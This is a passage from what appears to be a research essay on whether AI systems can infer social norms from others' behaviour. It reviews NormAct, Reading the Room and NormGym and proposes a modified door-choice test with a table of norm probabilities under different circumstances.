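But a probabilistic model can only choose a norm that is on its list, and nobody could list every arbitrary norm in advance. A language model could propose a few candidates, the probabilistic model could do the counting, and the language model could propose more if none fit. Li and colleagues didn't test this combination. Chen and colleagues used a similar one for relationships but compared it mainly with simpler probabilistic models, so their results don't show whether a language model alone would have done as well.

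### A test for forgone benefits

None of these experiments shows whether an AI system can infer a norm from what other people give up. In NormAct, the system itself has to take the less convenient route, and it usually has nobody to learn from. *Reading the Room* limited the newcomer to 200 words, so copying the other agents' habits, such as writing a sonnet before each answer, left it fewer words for anything else. But the other agents had no word limit, so their sonnets didn't require a sacrifice that the newcomer could learn from.

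NormGym comes closest to testing whether AI systems can learn norms from consequences. Its residents take longer routes to avoid breaking the norm, and a newcomer that worked out where they were going could notice the detours. But Li and colleagues didn't vary the length of the detours, and the newcomer could learn the norm more easily from the red crosses.

A modified version could leave out the red crosses and show the newcomer three residents, all of whom leave by the left door. The researchers would change only the circumstances. Suppose that the nearer door is worth 4 more to a resident, and that the other numbers are the same as for the ice-cream queue: a starting probability of 0.2, a penalty of 8 and β = 0.5. The newcomer should then reach these conclusions:

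| Circumstances | Probability that a norm requires the left door |
|---|---|
| The two doors are equally near | 0.65 |
| The right door is nearer | 0.99 |
| The right door is nearer, but visibly locked | 0.20 |
| The right door is nearer, but using it disturbs people the residents care about, which makes it worth only 1 more | 0.81 |

A newcomer that merely counted how many residents used each door would give the same answer in all four cases.
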